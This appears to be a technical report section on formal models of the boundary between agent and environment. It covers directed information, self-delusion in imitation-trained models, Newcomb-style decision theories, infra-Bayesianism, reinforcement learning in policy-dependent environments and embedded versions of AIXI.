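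One might infer something quite different from the record, because each output matches the next input nine times out of ten. In the recorded runs where x₂ and x₃ are both heads, the probability that y₁ and y₂ were also both heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a tester imposes the same two inputs, that probability is 0.25.

Information theory puts a number on this apparent foresight. Before seeing xₜ₊₁, an observer has one full bit of uncertainty about yₜ. After seeing it, the remaining uncertainty is

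−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

Each new input therefore contains 0.531 bits of information about the previous output, and I(y → x) is 0.531 × (n − 1) over n steps. An analyst who mistook the observed probabilities for the system's own rule would conclude that the system can foresee its inputs. That conclusion would fail in an environment that doesn't respond to the system's outputs, while S would still predict the system's behaviour correctly.

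### Finding modules in a record

To use the product formula, an engineer must already know where one side ends and the other begins. Boyd and colleagues also consider the reverse problem of dividing one large world model into modules. They offer two tests, both using the joint probabilities of the model's signals.

The first test, intransducibility, applies when the engineer can see the memory states. In a transducer, the past can affect future outputs only through the present memory state or the present and future inputs. At each time step, the test therefore measures how much information past inputs, outputs and memory states carry about future outputs and memory states, given the present memory state and the present and future inputs. The sum over all time steps is zero exactly when a transducer with those memory states could take x as input and produce y as output.

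The second test, acausality, uses inputs and outputs alone:

Σₜ I(y₁,…,yₜ ; xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂,… | x₁,…,xₜ).

Acausality, like I(y → x), is zero exactly when claim (2) holds. The two differ only in how they count delays. If an output comes back as an input k steps later, I(y → x) counts it once, but acausality counts it at each of the k steps of the delay.

To divide a world model, the algorithm searches for the smallest group of signals that could take the remaining signals as inputs. It separates that group as a module and repeats the search on the remaining signals until it can't separate any more groups. Sometimes several groups tie for smallest, so the same model can have more than one valid division.

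Boyd and colleagues apply the method to a more detailed version of their Mars rover, which now has a heater. The observable signals are the motor and heater commands, the camera image, the light level, the outside temperature, the internal thermometer and the battery voltage. The hidden states are position, weather, battery charge and internal temperature. They first remove the camera image together with position, because only the motor commands affect what the rover sees. They can't remove the battery by itself next, because its efficiency depends on temperature and knowing the temperature improves predictions of the voltage. They can't remove the heat signals by themselves either, because the heater needs power. They therefore remove power and heat together as one module. Finally, they remove the weather, which the rover's commands don't affect, leaving only the commands.

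An engineer can then leave out modules that a task doesn't need. The navigation module is enough to train the rover to drive by day. At night the rover stands still and must keep warm without draining its battery, so the engineer drops navigation and keeps the weather module and the combined power-and-heat module.

The rover is an invented example, and Boyd and colleagues did not apply the method to trained models. Both tests need the probabilities of long histories, which are often impractical to calculate. The more important limit here is the restriction to feedforward networks, which have no feedback.

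The tests can still identify the direction of influence in the coin-tossing system. Acausality from x to y is 0.531 bits per step, so x cannot be the input of a feedforward module that outputs y. Acausality from y to x is zero. The algorithm therefore places the environment downstream of the system, which is correct because the system affects the environment but ignores its own inputs.

The loop closes if the system copies too, so that yₜ equals xₜ with probability 0.9 and xₜ₊₁ equals yₜ with probability 0.9. Given xₜ but not yₜ, xₜ₊₁ differs from xₜ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, an uncertainty of 0.680 bits. Learning yₜ reduces the uncertainty to 0.469 bits, so acausality is 0.211 bits per step, and by symmetry it is the same in the other direction. The algorithm would therefore leave system and environment as one module, even though they are two separate machines without memory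 and a tester could find both rules by feeding each machine a few hundred symbols. The product formula still holds under feedback, but tests that look for modules by checking claim (2) no longer work.

### Measuring influence in each direction

The usual measure of dependence, mutual information, is the same in both directions, so it cannot show how much of the dependence in a loop comes from the system and how much from the environment. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two. The quantity I(y → x) is one half of it. The other half is

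I(x → y) = Σₜ I(x₁,…,xₜ ; yₜ | y₁,…,yₜ₋₁),

the information that the inputs so far add about each output, given the earlier outputs. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the two halves always add up to the whole:

I(x ; y) = I(x → y) + I(y → x).

This conservation law follows from the product formula. Mutual information is the average logarithm of Pr(x, y) ÷ (Pr(x) Pr(y)). Replacing Pr(x, y) with S × E turns this ratio into (S ÷ Pr(y)) × (E ÷ Pr(x)). The average logarithm of the first factor is I(x → y), which measures how much the system's outputs depend on what it receives. That of the second is I(y → x), which measures how much the environment's outputs depend on what the environment receives.

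The table applies this to the coin-tossing and copying machines. All values are in bits per step over a long run, and copying succeeds with probability 0.9 except in the last row.

| System | Environment | I(x → y) | I(y → x) | I(x ; y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses coins | Copies | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Copies | Tosses coins | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copies | Copies | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.422 |
| Copies perfectly | Copies perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

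In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use the two halves to describe agents. An agent's empowerment is its ability to influence what it will later observe, and its plasticity is the extent to which its observations influence what it does. For a given agent and environment, these are I(y → x) and I(x → y) respectively. The definitions are the same for agent and environment, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In two-player poker, the more one player's bets can sway the other, the more empowered the first player is and the more plastic the second.

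Massey's measure covers a whole run from its first step. Abel and colleagues extend it to any two stretches of time and prove that a conservation law still holds. A researcher can then ask how much an agent's inputs in its first week affect its outputs a year later, which is useful for studying systems that learn.

The law also implies a trade-off between plasticity and empowerment. Their sum over the same period is limited, because mutual information cannot exceed the information capacity of either sequence. With two possible symbols on each side, the limit is one bit per step. Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn something new at every step but controls nothing. In the last room the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse has complete control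 but observes only what it has just caused. The rooms in between offer mixtures of the two.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in both measures. They are zero for two perfect copiers, even though the copiers respond to each other at every step, because nothing is uncertain after the first symbol. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic environment forces plasticity to zero. Their general definition addresses this by taking the highest value over a set of environments. If the set includes one that tosses coins, the perfect copier has a plasticity of one bit per step.

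Taking the maximum over all environments also matters for modular analysis, because the maximum, like the interface, is a property of the system alone. In a single environment, I(x → y) depends on both the system and the environment, so a low value may mean that the system ignores its inputs or that the environment sends it nothing new. The maximum is zero for a system that follows a fixed script, and for one whose outputs depend only on its own earlier outputs.

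High plasticity is not necessarily useful. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) calculated policies that maximise an approximation of it in small simulated worlds. In a world with two states and two actions, the policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger world, the agent could enter a room it fully controlled or one that moved it around at random, and it headed for the random one. Lucas and Precup also prove that the best policy for their measure needs no randomness. This explains the lack of empowerment, because the outputs of a deterministic policy add no information to a record of its inputs.

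### Models that take their own outputs as evidence

An engineer can analyse S and E separately even when the system fails to distinguish them. A model that learned to predict a sequence of inputs and outputs can also generate the outputs, by choosing what it predicts will come next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why such a model may treat its own choices as information about the world, and call the resulting errors "delusions".

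In the smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A developer trains a model on records of the expert's choices and what the boxes contained, but the records don't include how the expert knew. Let h be the hidden location of the prize, y the choice of box, and x the content that appears. The model works perfectly as a predictor. When the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize, and a prize appears.

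Now let the model choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. In its training data the chosen box always held the prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain. The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention:

Pr(x = prize | y) = 1, but Pr(x = prize | do(y)) = ½.

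In the expert's records, h affects both the choice and the content of the box, so the joint probability is a mixture over h and does not split into the product S × E. When the model chooses for itself, its choice no longer depends on h, and the probability splits again. The model goes wrong by applying the pattern in the expert's records to its own choices.

In repeated decisions, this mistake can make a model more confident in an action that has just failed. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert, who knows which lever is best, pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. This is three times as likely if lever 3 is an ordinary lever as if it is the best one, so the odds of lever 3 against any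 other lever should fall to a third. But a model that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. The odds therefore double, and the model becomes more confident in lever 3 despite the loss.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, it spent most of the rounds on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it tried several levers first, and in every run it pulled the best one in at least four of the last five rounds.

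Language models face the same problem, since they learn from text whose writers knew things that the text does not state. Suppose a model invents the claim that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers. When that sentence enters the conversation history, the model may treat it as it would treat a sentence by someone who had read the menu. To avoid this, a model should update its estimate of h on what the user wrote and leave out the factor for its own words:

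- own words as evidence: Pr(h | x₁, y₁, x₂) ∝ Pr(h) Pr(x₁ | h) Pr(y₁ | h, x₁) Pr(x₂ | h, x₁, y₁)
- own words as intervention: Pr(h | x₁, do(y₁), x₂) ∝ Pr(h) Pr(x₁ | h) Pr(x₂ | h, x₁, y₁)

The model's words still matter in the second formula, because x₂ is the user's reply to them and has to be interpreted as one. In the product formula, the model should learn about the environment only from E.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method with this effect, called counterfactual teaching. The model makes its own choice, and that choice stays in the history. The expert, who knows h, then reveals what the right choice would have been, and the developer adjusts the model to make that choice more probable. The model's earlier choices in these histories were made without knowledge of h, so it learns not to treat them as evidence about h.

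The method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so recordings of experts are not enough in general. If the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from a case with a different hidden cause h. More recordings do not solve this, because the hidden cause affects all of them. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

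The harm delusions do depends on the inputs. If a prompt already makes h clear, the model's own words add little evidence, and the two formulas nearly agree. They differ greatly when the prompt is ambiguous and the model cannot gather more information. The argument also applies mainly to models that imitate. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, and engineers normally treat the system's actions as choices made from outside the model of the world, which gives the correct update. Rewarding a language model for the results of its own outputs should therefore help reduce delusions, since a model that keeps pulling a losing lever receives less reward.

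### The objection from training

Analysing S and E separately requires S to stay the same when E changes. The most serious objection is that training is designed to make S depend on E. Kenton and colleagues, who define agents by this kind of adaptation, describe two experiments to detect it. In the first, the mouse and cheese experiment, the experimenter changes the environment's rule and gives the system time to adapt. The second repeats the change after cutting the link between choice and consequence, for instance by placing the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. If the location of the cheese no longer affects the mouse's policy, the mouse had been adapting because of what its choices would achieve.

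Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods which assume independent mechanisms are unreliable wherever agents help produce the data. They say likely cases include social data and the data that reinforcement learning systems generate during training.

One of their examples shows how studying a part by itself can mislead. In a common reinforcement learning design, one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each possible action, and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest predicted reward. If someone changes how actions affect the world but holds the critic fixed, the actor does not adapt, because it responds only to the critic's scores. The critic does adapt when it is allowed to train, but its objective is only to predict rewards accurately. An analyst who treats the critic as the only agent could therefore conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world.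 But together the two components steer the world towards high reward. A defender of modular analysis can answer that the analyst left out a connection, since the environment changes the critic and the critic changes the actor. But to include that connection, the analyst must study the components as they train, when their rules are still changing.

The simplest reply to the objection is to analyse the system after training ends. Kenton and colleagues accept that a frozen policy generally no longer adapts. Its interface is then fixed, and a developer can combine it with the interface of any environment that appears after release.

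This is less clear-cut for frozen systems with memory. Suppose a frozen language model controls a heater, and a user tells it that the heater now cools the room. The model may well behave differently from then on. We could say that its policy has adapted to a change in the environment, or that the same policy has received a new input. The product formula uses the second description, in which S already covers the model's response to every possible message.

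The choice of description also affects the test for agency. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in a diagram like the mouse diagram only if the modeller draws the mechanisms as separate variables, although the diagrams with and without them describe essentially the same situation. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness, based on predictive accuracy, that needs no mechanism variables.

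The same reply is available for systems that never stop learning, if we treat their weights as part of the memory rather than part of the rule. The learning procedure is then a transducer that takes in data and rewards, emits outputs and updates its weights by a fixed rule, so claim (4) holds again for this larger system. Fiderer and colleagues distinguish similarly between an agent's read-only memory, which holds its fixed rule, and its adaptive memory, which records what has happened to it. When the cheese moves, the mouse's history of successes and failures changes, and so do its choices, but the rule that leads from history to choice stays the same.

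The interface of that larger system is much harder to measure. Ten thousand prompts to a frozen model test only one state of its memory. To find out how the learning system would respond to a different environment, a developer would have to train it there, or in a good simulation. The environment can also affect the rule without going through x. If designers choose a different learning procedure because they know where the product will run, S depends on E again, as in the thermostat example. Including the designers in the system would restore the formula in principle, but nobody could measure that system's interface, because a company can't be reset and tested on different inputs.

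## Environments that depend on the system's policy

Training can make the system's policy depend on the environment. The environment's rule for producing inputs may also depend on the policy if the world contains copies of the system or something that predicts it. Claim (3) then fails, and nobody can measure the environment's interface once and reuse the result for every system.

### The player and the embedded agent

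Demski and Garrabrant compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, an agent embedded in her environment. Alexei can model every possible game and work out what each sequence of button presses would do. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store a full model of it. She is made of the same parts as everything else, so the world can change her. Her choice is also a fact about the world, and only one of her possible actions ever happens, so it is unclear what function she should maximise.

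AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei. In this report's notation, and with the reward r as part of each input, it chooses

yₜ = argmax over yₜ of Σ max Σ … max Σ [r(xₜ₊₁) + … + r(xₘ₊₁)] × Σ 2^(−length of q).

The last sum runs over every program q that turns the outputs y₁,…,yₘ into the inputs x₁,…,xₘ₊₁. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The alternating sums and maxima, which extend to step m, average over each future input and take the best output in reply. Because q receives only the outputs, claim (3) is part of the formula.

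The formula also excludes AIXI from its own hypotheses, because it includes only computable environments and AIXI is uncomputable, so no program q contains an exact copy of it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI's predictions still lose only a bounded amount compared with those of any computable predictor, even if the true world is not among its hypotheses. The known guarantees for its actions, however, require the true world to be among them.

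### A prediction the agent can see

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) analyses the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which shows how an input can depend on a policy. An agent faces two transparent boxes, and the small one holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large one if it expected the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and has otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent takes the small box whenever the large one is empty.

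| Policy on seeing the large box full | Large box full | Large box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 | 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 × $1,001,000 | 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |

Here x₁ is what the agent sees and y₁ is what it takes. There is no feedback, because y₁ comes after x₁ and cannot affect it. If an experimenter physically forced the agent to take both boxes, the contents would stay the same. Yet the probability that x₁ is "full" is 0.99 under one policy and 0.01 under the other. In the product formula, the factor E would change whenever S changed.

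With these prizes, taking only the large box pays more on average once the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.03 per cent. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that problems with this structure are fairly common because the predictor does not need to be very accurate. For example, employers guess better than chance whether employees are trustworthy. Predictions of an AI system could be much more accurate, because the predictor may have the system's source code.

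A programmer can make an environment depend on an agent's policy by having the environment run a copy of the agent. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies environments of this kind. In one of them, after each output from the agent, the environment runs the copy on the same history with every reward changed to zero. The agent gains a point if the copy chooses the same output and loses a point if it doesn't, so the environment rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. An agent might learn this pattern from its rewards and begin to ignore them. But the copy's history contains only zero rewards, which give it no evidence of the pattern, so the copy may act differently, and the agent then loses a point.

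### The case for taking both boxes

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and it recommends taking both boxes. The predictor has already made her prediction and left, so the agent's choice cannot change what is in the large box. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more than taking only the large one, whether the large box is full ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 instead of nothing).

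Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. It also recommends taking both boxes here, because the agent can already see the money and learns nothing more from its choice. The two theories disagree about the original problem, in which the large box is opaque and taking only that box is evidence that it is full. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and his co-authors cite, 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes in the opaque version and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

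Causal decision theorists accept that people who take one box usually end up richer, but they answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. They argue that a predictor could also enrich people who always pick the alphabetically first option, and this would not make alphabetical choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor rewards a way of reasoning, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, so any agent can earn the million by predictably taking one box.

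They also compare Newcomb's problem with a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable in the city. The driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, but the driver usually leaves behind a hitchhiker who would not pay. Many people think it is rational to pay the driver and also to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have the same structure.

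The dispute is about which act is rational once the box is in view. Both sides agree on the probabilities in the table, so both accept that the input depends on the policy. They can also agree on how to design an agent before the predictor examines it. Even a causal decision theorist should write a policy that takes one box, because writing that policy causes the box to be full. For a developer releasing an AI system, the relevant moment is usually this design stage.

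### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes the earlier moment the standard for every decision. The agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. In the box problem, an agent that chooses acts waits for x₁ and then maximises the payoff U(x₁, y₁) over y₁. An agent that chooses policies instead maximises

Σ Pr(x₁ | do(π)) × U(x₁, π(x₁))

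over policies π, where the sum covers both possible inputs. The probability of the input now depends on the policy, and the maximum is the $990,010 in the table.

Functional decision theory leads to the same choice by treating a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent and the predictor's model of the agent both compute that function, so their results agree without any signal passing between them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, it imagines the function giving a different result everywhere, including in the predictor's model. Even an agent looking at a full box therefore concludes that, if it were the kind of agent that takes both, the box would probably have been empty. Yudkowsky and Soares's main equations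 vary the function's output for one input at a time, though they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once.

Choosing policies also lets an agent keep secrets. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she shows only low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents every time, so an agent that chooses policies keeps even a low card hidden.

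The support for these theories comes mainly from worked dilemmas like these, and the theories have two large drawbacks. The earlier self must foresee every situation that might arise, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do. The agent also needs to know what else would change if its function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares consider finding the structure of these dependencies from observation and experiment to be perhaps the largest open problem in functional decision theory. Pearl's methods can recover causes from data, but no comparable method exists for working out what would follow from a false statement about a mathematical function.

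### Agents that know what they will do

Demski and Garrabrant show that such reasoning can go badly wrong even in a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. Their agent knows its own program and its world's program. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10.

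Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose there is a proof of P, and the agent finds it and takes the 5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, then P is true, and the agent's own logic can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this implication can also prove P. An agent that searches long enough will therefore find a proof of P and take the 5.

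Probabilities have a similar problem. An agent that is certain it will take the 5 assigns probability zero to taking the 10. Its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random to learn its consequences. But an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a matter of policy. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or regards it as a one-off, but the interviewer would not hire an agent whose policy is to steal. Random trials estimate the effect of an action, Pr(x | do(y)), while the agent needs the effect of its policy, Pr(x | do(π)).

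### Hidden causes over many steps

Everitt and colleagues keep acts as the objects of choice and change what the agent infers from them. They replace AIXI's separate agent and environment with a model in which a hidden state s can influence both the agent's outputs and its inputs. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box, which is correlated with the agent's choice through the prediction. The theories differ in what the agent believes about s when it considers an output yₜ after the history h:

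- causal: Pr(s | h)
- action-evidential: Pr(s | h, yₜ)
- policy-evidential: Pr(s | h, the policy from step t onwards).

The second theory treats the next output as evidence about the hidden state, and the third also uses what the agent would do in future situations. A causal theory could likewise treat either the next output or the whole future policy as an intervention. Everitt and colleagues prove that both versions predict the next input identically, because interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state, so there is only one sequential causal theory but two evidential ones.

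They programmed all three theories and ran them on five problems. In the contract problem, before the prediction is made, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign an agreement that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes people want to stroke cats, and the agent must decide whether to stroke a kitten. Stroking is pleasant and does not cause infection, but it is evidence of infection. The last problem adds a doctor who can detect and remove the parasite for a fee.

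| Problem | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque Newcomb | takes both | takes one | takes one |
| With a contract | signs, takes one | doesn't sign, takes one | doesn't sign, takes one |
| With a chance to look first | indifferent to looking, takes both | doesn't look, takes one | doesn't look, takes one |
| Toxoplasmosis | strokes | doesn't stroke | doesn't stroke |
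| With a doctor | sees doctor, strokes | sees doctor, doesn't stroke | skips doctor, doesn't stroke |

The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it already knows it would not stroke a kitten, which it takes as evidence that it is healthy. The evidential agents that refuse to look into the box turn down free information because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents. The causal agent pays $300,000 for a contract that binds it to a choice the others make for free. With a 99 per cent predictor, the contract is still worth buying, because the agent expects about $690,000 after the fee, compared with $11,000 without the contract.

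Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much the agent wins, and conclude that neither kind of theory is the final answer. Their model also has limitations. It must give every output a nonzero probability, because the agent cannot condition on an impossible one. The modeller must also decide which uncertainties belong to the hidden state and which are ordinary randomness. This decision affects the causal agent's choices, but no general principle exists for making it. The model also omits purely logical links, such as the one between two players that run the same code.

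### Redrawing the boundary

The theories discussed so far take the boundary between agent and environment as given. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat it as one of many ways to divide the same world. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. One can write the frame as a table with options as rows and environment states as columns.

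The usual table for Newcomb's problem has the agent's acts as rows and the contents of the large box as columns. The probabilities of the columns then depend on the row, so claim (3) fails. For the transparent problem, we could instead use policies as rows and the predictor's success as columns.

| Policy on seeing a full box | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
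| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In this frame, the column probabilities are the same for both rows, and ordinary expected-value reasoning gives $990,010 and $11,000. The dependence is now in the payoffs in the cells instead of the probabilities. Where one draws the boundary can therefore partly determine whether an environment depends on the policy.

Garrabrant and his co-authors compare frames using a pair of functions called a morphism. One function sends each option in the first frame to an option in the second, and the other sends each environment state in the second frame back to a state in the first. An option and its counterpart must lead to the same world when the environment states also correspond. In their example, a driver who can take the seaside road or the motorway discovers a country road. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one because both old options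 still exist and have the same results in every kind of weather.

In this framework, two frames are equivalent if they match after duplicate rows and columns are deleted, so two options that lead to the same world in every environment state count as the same option. The framework also describes agents inside other agents, such as a sales department inside a company. An agent that commits itself to something becomes a subagent of its earlier self, with fewer options.

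The framework lets the user choose the frame, so it has no single correct boundary. But each frame still assumes an agent that can freely choose any of its options, whatever the state of the environment. The framework therefore doesn't explain how Emmy can choose freely in a world that already includes her choice.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators developed, replaces the agent's single probability distribution with a set of distributions. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected result across the set is highest. The framework can describe a policy-dependent environment using only environments with fixed rules.

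The set includes an environment for each prediction the predictor might have made. The theory assigns an infinite reward to any history in which the agent contradicts the prediction. An infinite reward can never be the worst case, so the agent in effect ignores environments in which the predictor was wrong about its policy. In the transparent problem, where the box still has the wrong contents 1 per cent of the time, the expected results are as follows.

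| Policy on seeing a full box | "Takes one" predicted | "Takes both" predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | $990,010 | infinite | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The agent takes only the large box, but this depends on the predictor being wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the predictor never errs, the large box is always empty in the environment where the prediction is "takes both". An agent that would have taken only the large box never gets the chance, so it never contradicts the prediction and collects $1,000. Both policies then have a worst case of $1,000, and the theory does not rank one above the other.

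*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the approach to learning agents, and argues that causal and evidential decision theories both misdescribe the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. The main drawback is that an agent that plans for the worst environment in its set may give up a large gain in a likely environment to avoid a small loss in an unlikely one. The designer must also anticipate the predictor, because the set has to contain an environment for each possible prediction.

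### What reinforcement learners do

Most AI systems don't follow an explicit decision theory, so their behaviour in these environments depends on how they learn. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They generalised the standard model of reinforcement learning by letting inputs and rewards depend directly on the policy as well as on the act.

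One hypothetical example is a self-driving car whose developers test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which style is being tested, so they treat the car the same way on both kinds of day, and careful driving performs better. After release, people learn that these cars are always careful and begin to cut in front of them. Careful driving then makes journeys much longer and loses some of its safety benefit. The test measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of having a policy of always driving carefully.

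Bell and colleagues consider agents that estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10p. Taking both is always better by 5, whatever p is. But the average reward of the policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

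which is highest when the agent always takes one box. The learner correctly estimates that taking both is better and shifts towards it, so its average reward falls towards 5. It behaves like a causal decision theorist without having been programmed as one.

A policy is ratifiable if every act it uses is the best available, given that the agent has that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner that favours acts with higher estimated value settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate, that policy must be ratifiable. Otherwise another act would have a higher estimated value, and the learner would move towards it. They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists when inputs and rewards depend continuously on the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

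The learner may also never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits there. The best policy is to choose at random with equal probability, which is also the only ratifiable policy. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't randomise like this, so it can't converge. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a loss reduced the reward by ten times as much as a win increased it, such learners kept changing which move they played most often, and each cycle took longer than the last.

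In an earlier experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), ordinary learners settled on the choice with the highest expected utility, which seems to contradict the result on Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues' analysis suggests an explanation. If the predictor forecasts each individual act with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem reduces to the standard model. With a 99 per cent predictor and an opaque box, the learner would receive an average of $990,000 after taking one box and $11,000 after taking both, so it would learn to take one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows only the policy's probabilities, so on any single trial the act gives no information about the contents of the box.

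The learner could instead estimate the value of whole policies. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite usually finds that such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider. This approach is difficult because there are so many policies. Ten possible inputs and two possible outputs already allow 1,024 deterministic policies. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy, so they think methods that estimate the value of acts are still the most realistic starting point.

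### Agents that predict themselves

Researchers have also tried to turn AIXI into an embedded agent. The most direct way is to use the same programs to predict both its inputs and its outputs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the result "joint AIXI" and analyse it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Each program in joint AIXI's mixture gains weight by predicting the agent's outputs as well as its inputs. The agent's choices therefore change what it believes about the world, as in evidential decision theory.

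Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn one of the simplest environments, in which every input copies the preceding output. Ordinary AIXI gives the copying program a fixed initial weight, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct inputs never falls below some positive number. For joint AIXI, that probability falls to zero on some sequence of outputs.

The failure can be partly repaired. The probabilities in the universal mixture can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing symbols. If they are rescaled to add up to one at each step, joint AIXI's predictions become accurate in every deterministic environment in its class, whatever it outputs. It is not known whether this extends to environments with randomness.

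The negative result is also limited because an adversary chose the harmful sequence of outputs, and no computer program can generate it. Joint AIXI chooses its own outputs and may never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in practice.

The underlying problem is that joint AIXI, like AIXI, is not among its own hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why simply adding it does not help. Suppose two agents each consider a list of policies the other might have, and each works out its best response. If the first agent's best response is missing from the second agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs, and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that response changes the first agent's best response, which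 may then be missing from the second agent's list. The solution requires a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to itself.

A reflective oracle makes such a set possible. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same device. It avoids contradictions by answering some borderline questions at random. Wyeth and Hutter favour this approach, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, but they note that the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power. Meulemans and colleagues extend the oracle construction to embedded agents and prove that an alternative exists, which they call a reflective universal inductor.

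One proposed agent forms beliefs about "universes", each containing both the agent and its environment. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions of its own outputs and of its inputs converge to the true probabilities. This holds even while other agents are learning about the agent.

The agent also starts out expecting to meet agents like itself. Suppose its program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000 bits, whereas describing two unrelated programs of that length takes 2,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives a universe with two copies roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of any particular universe with two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share information, so they are never independent in the agent's beliefs.

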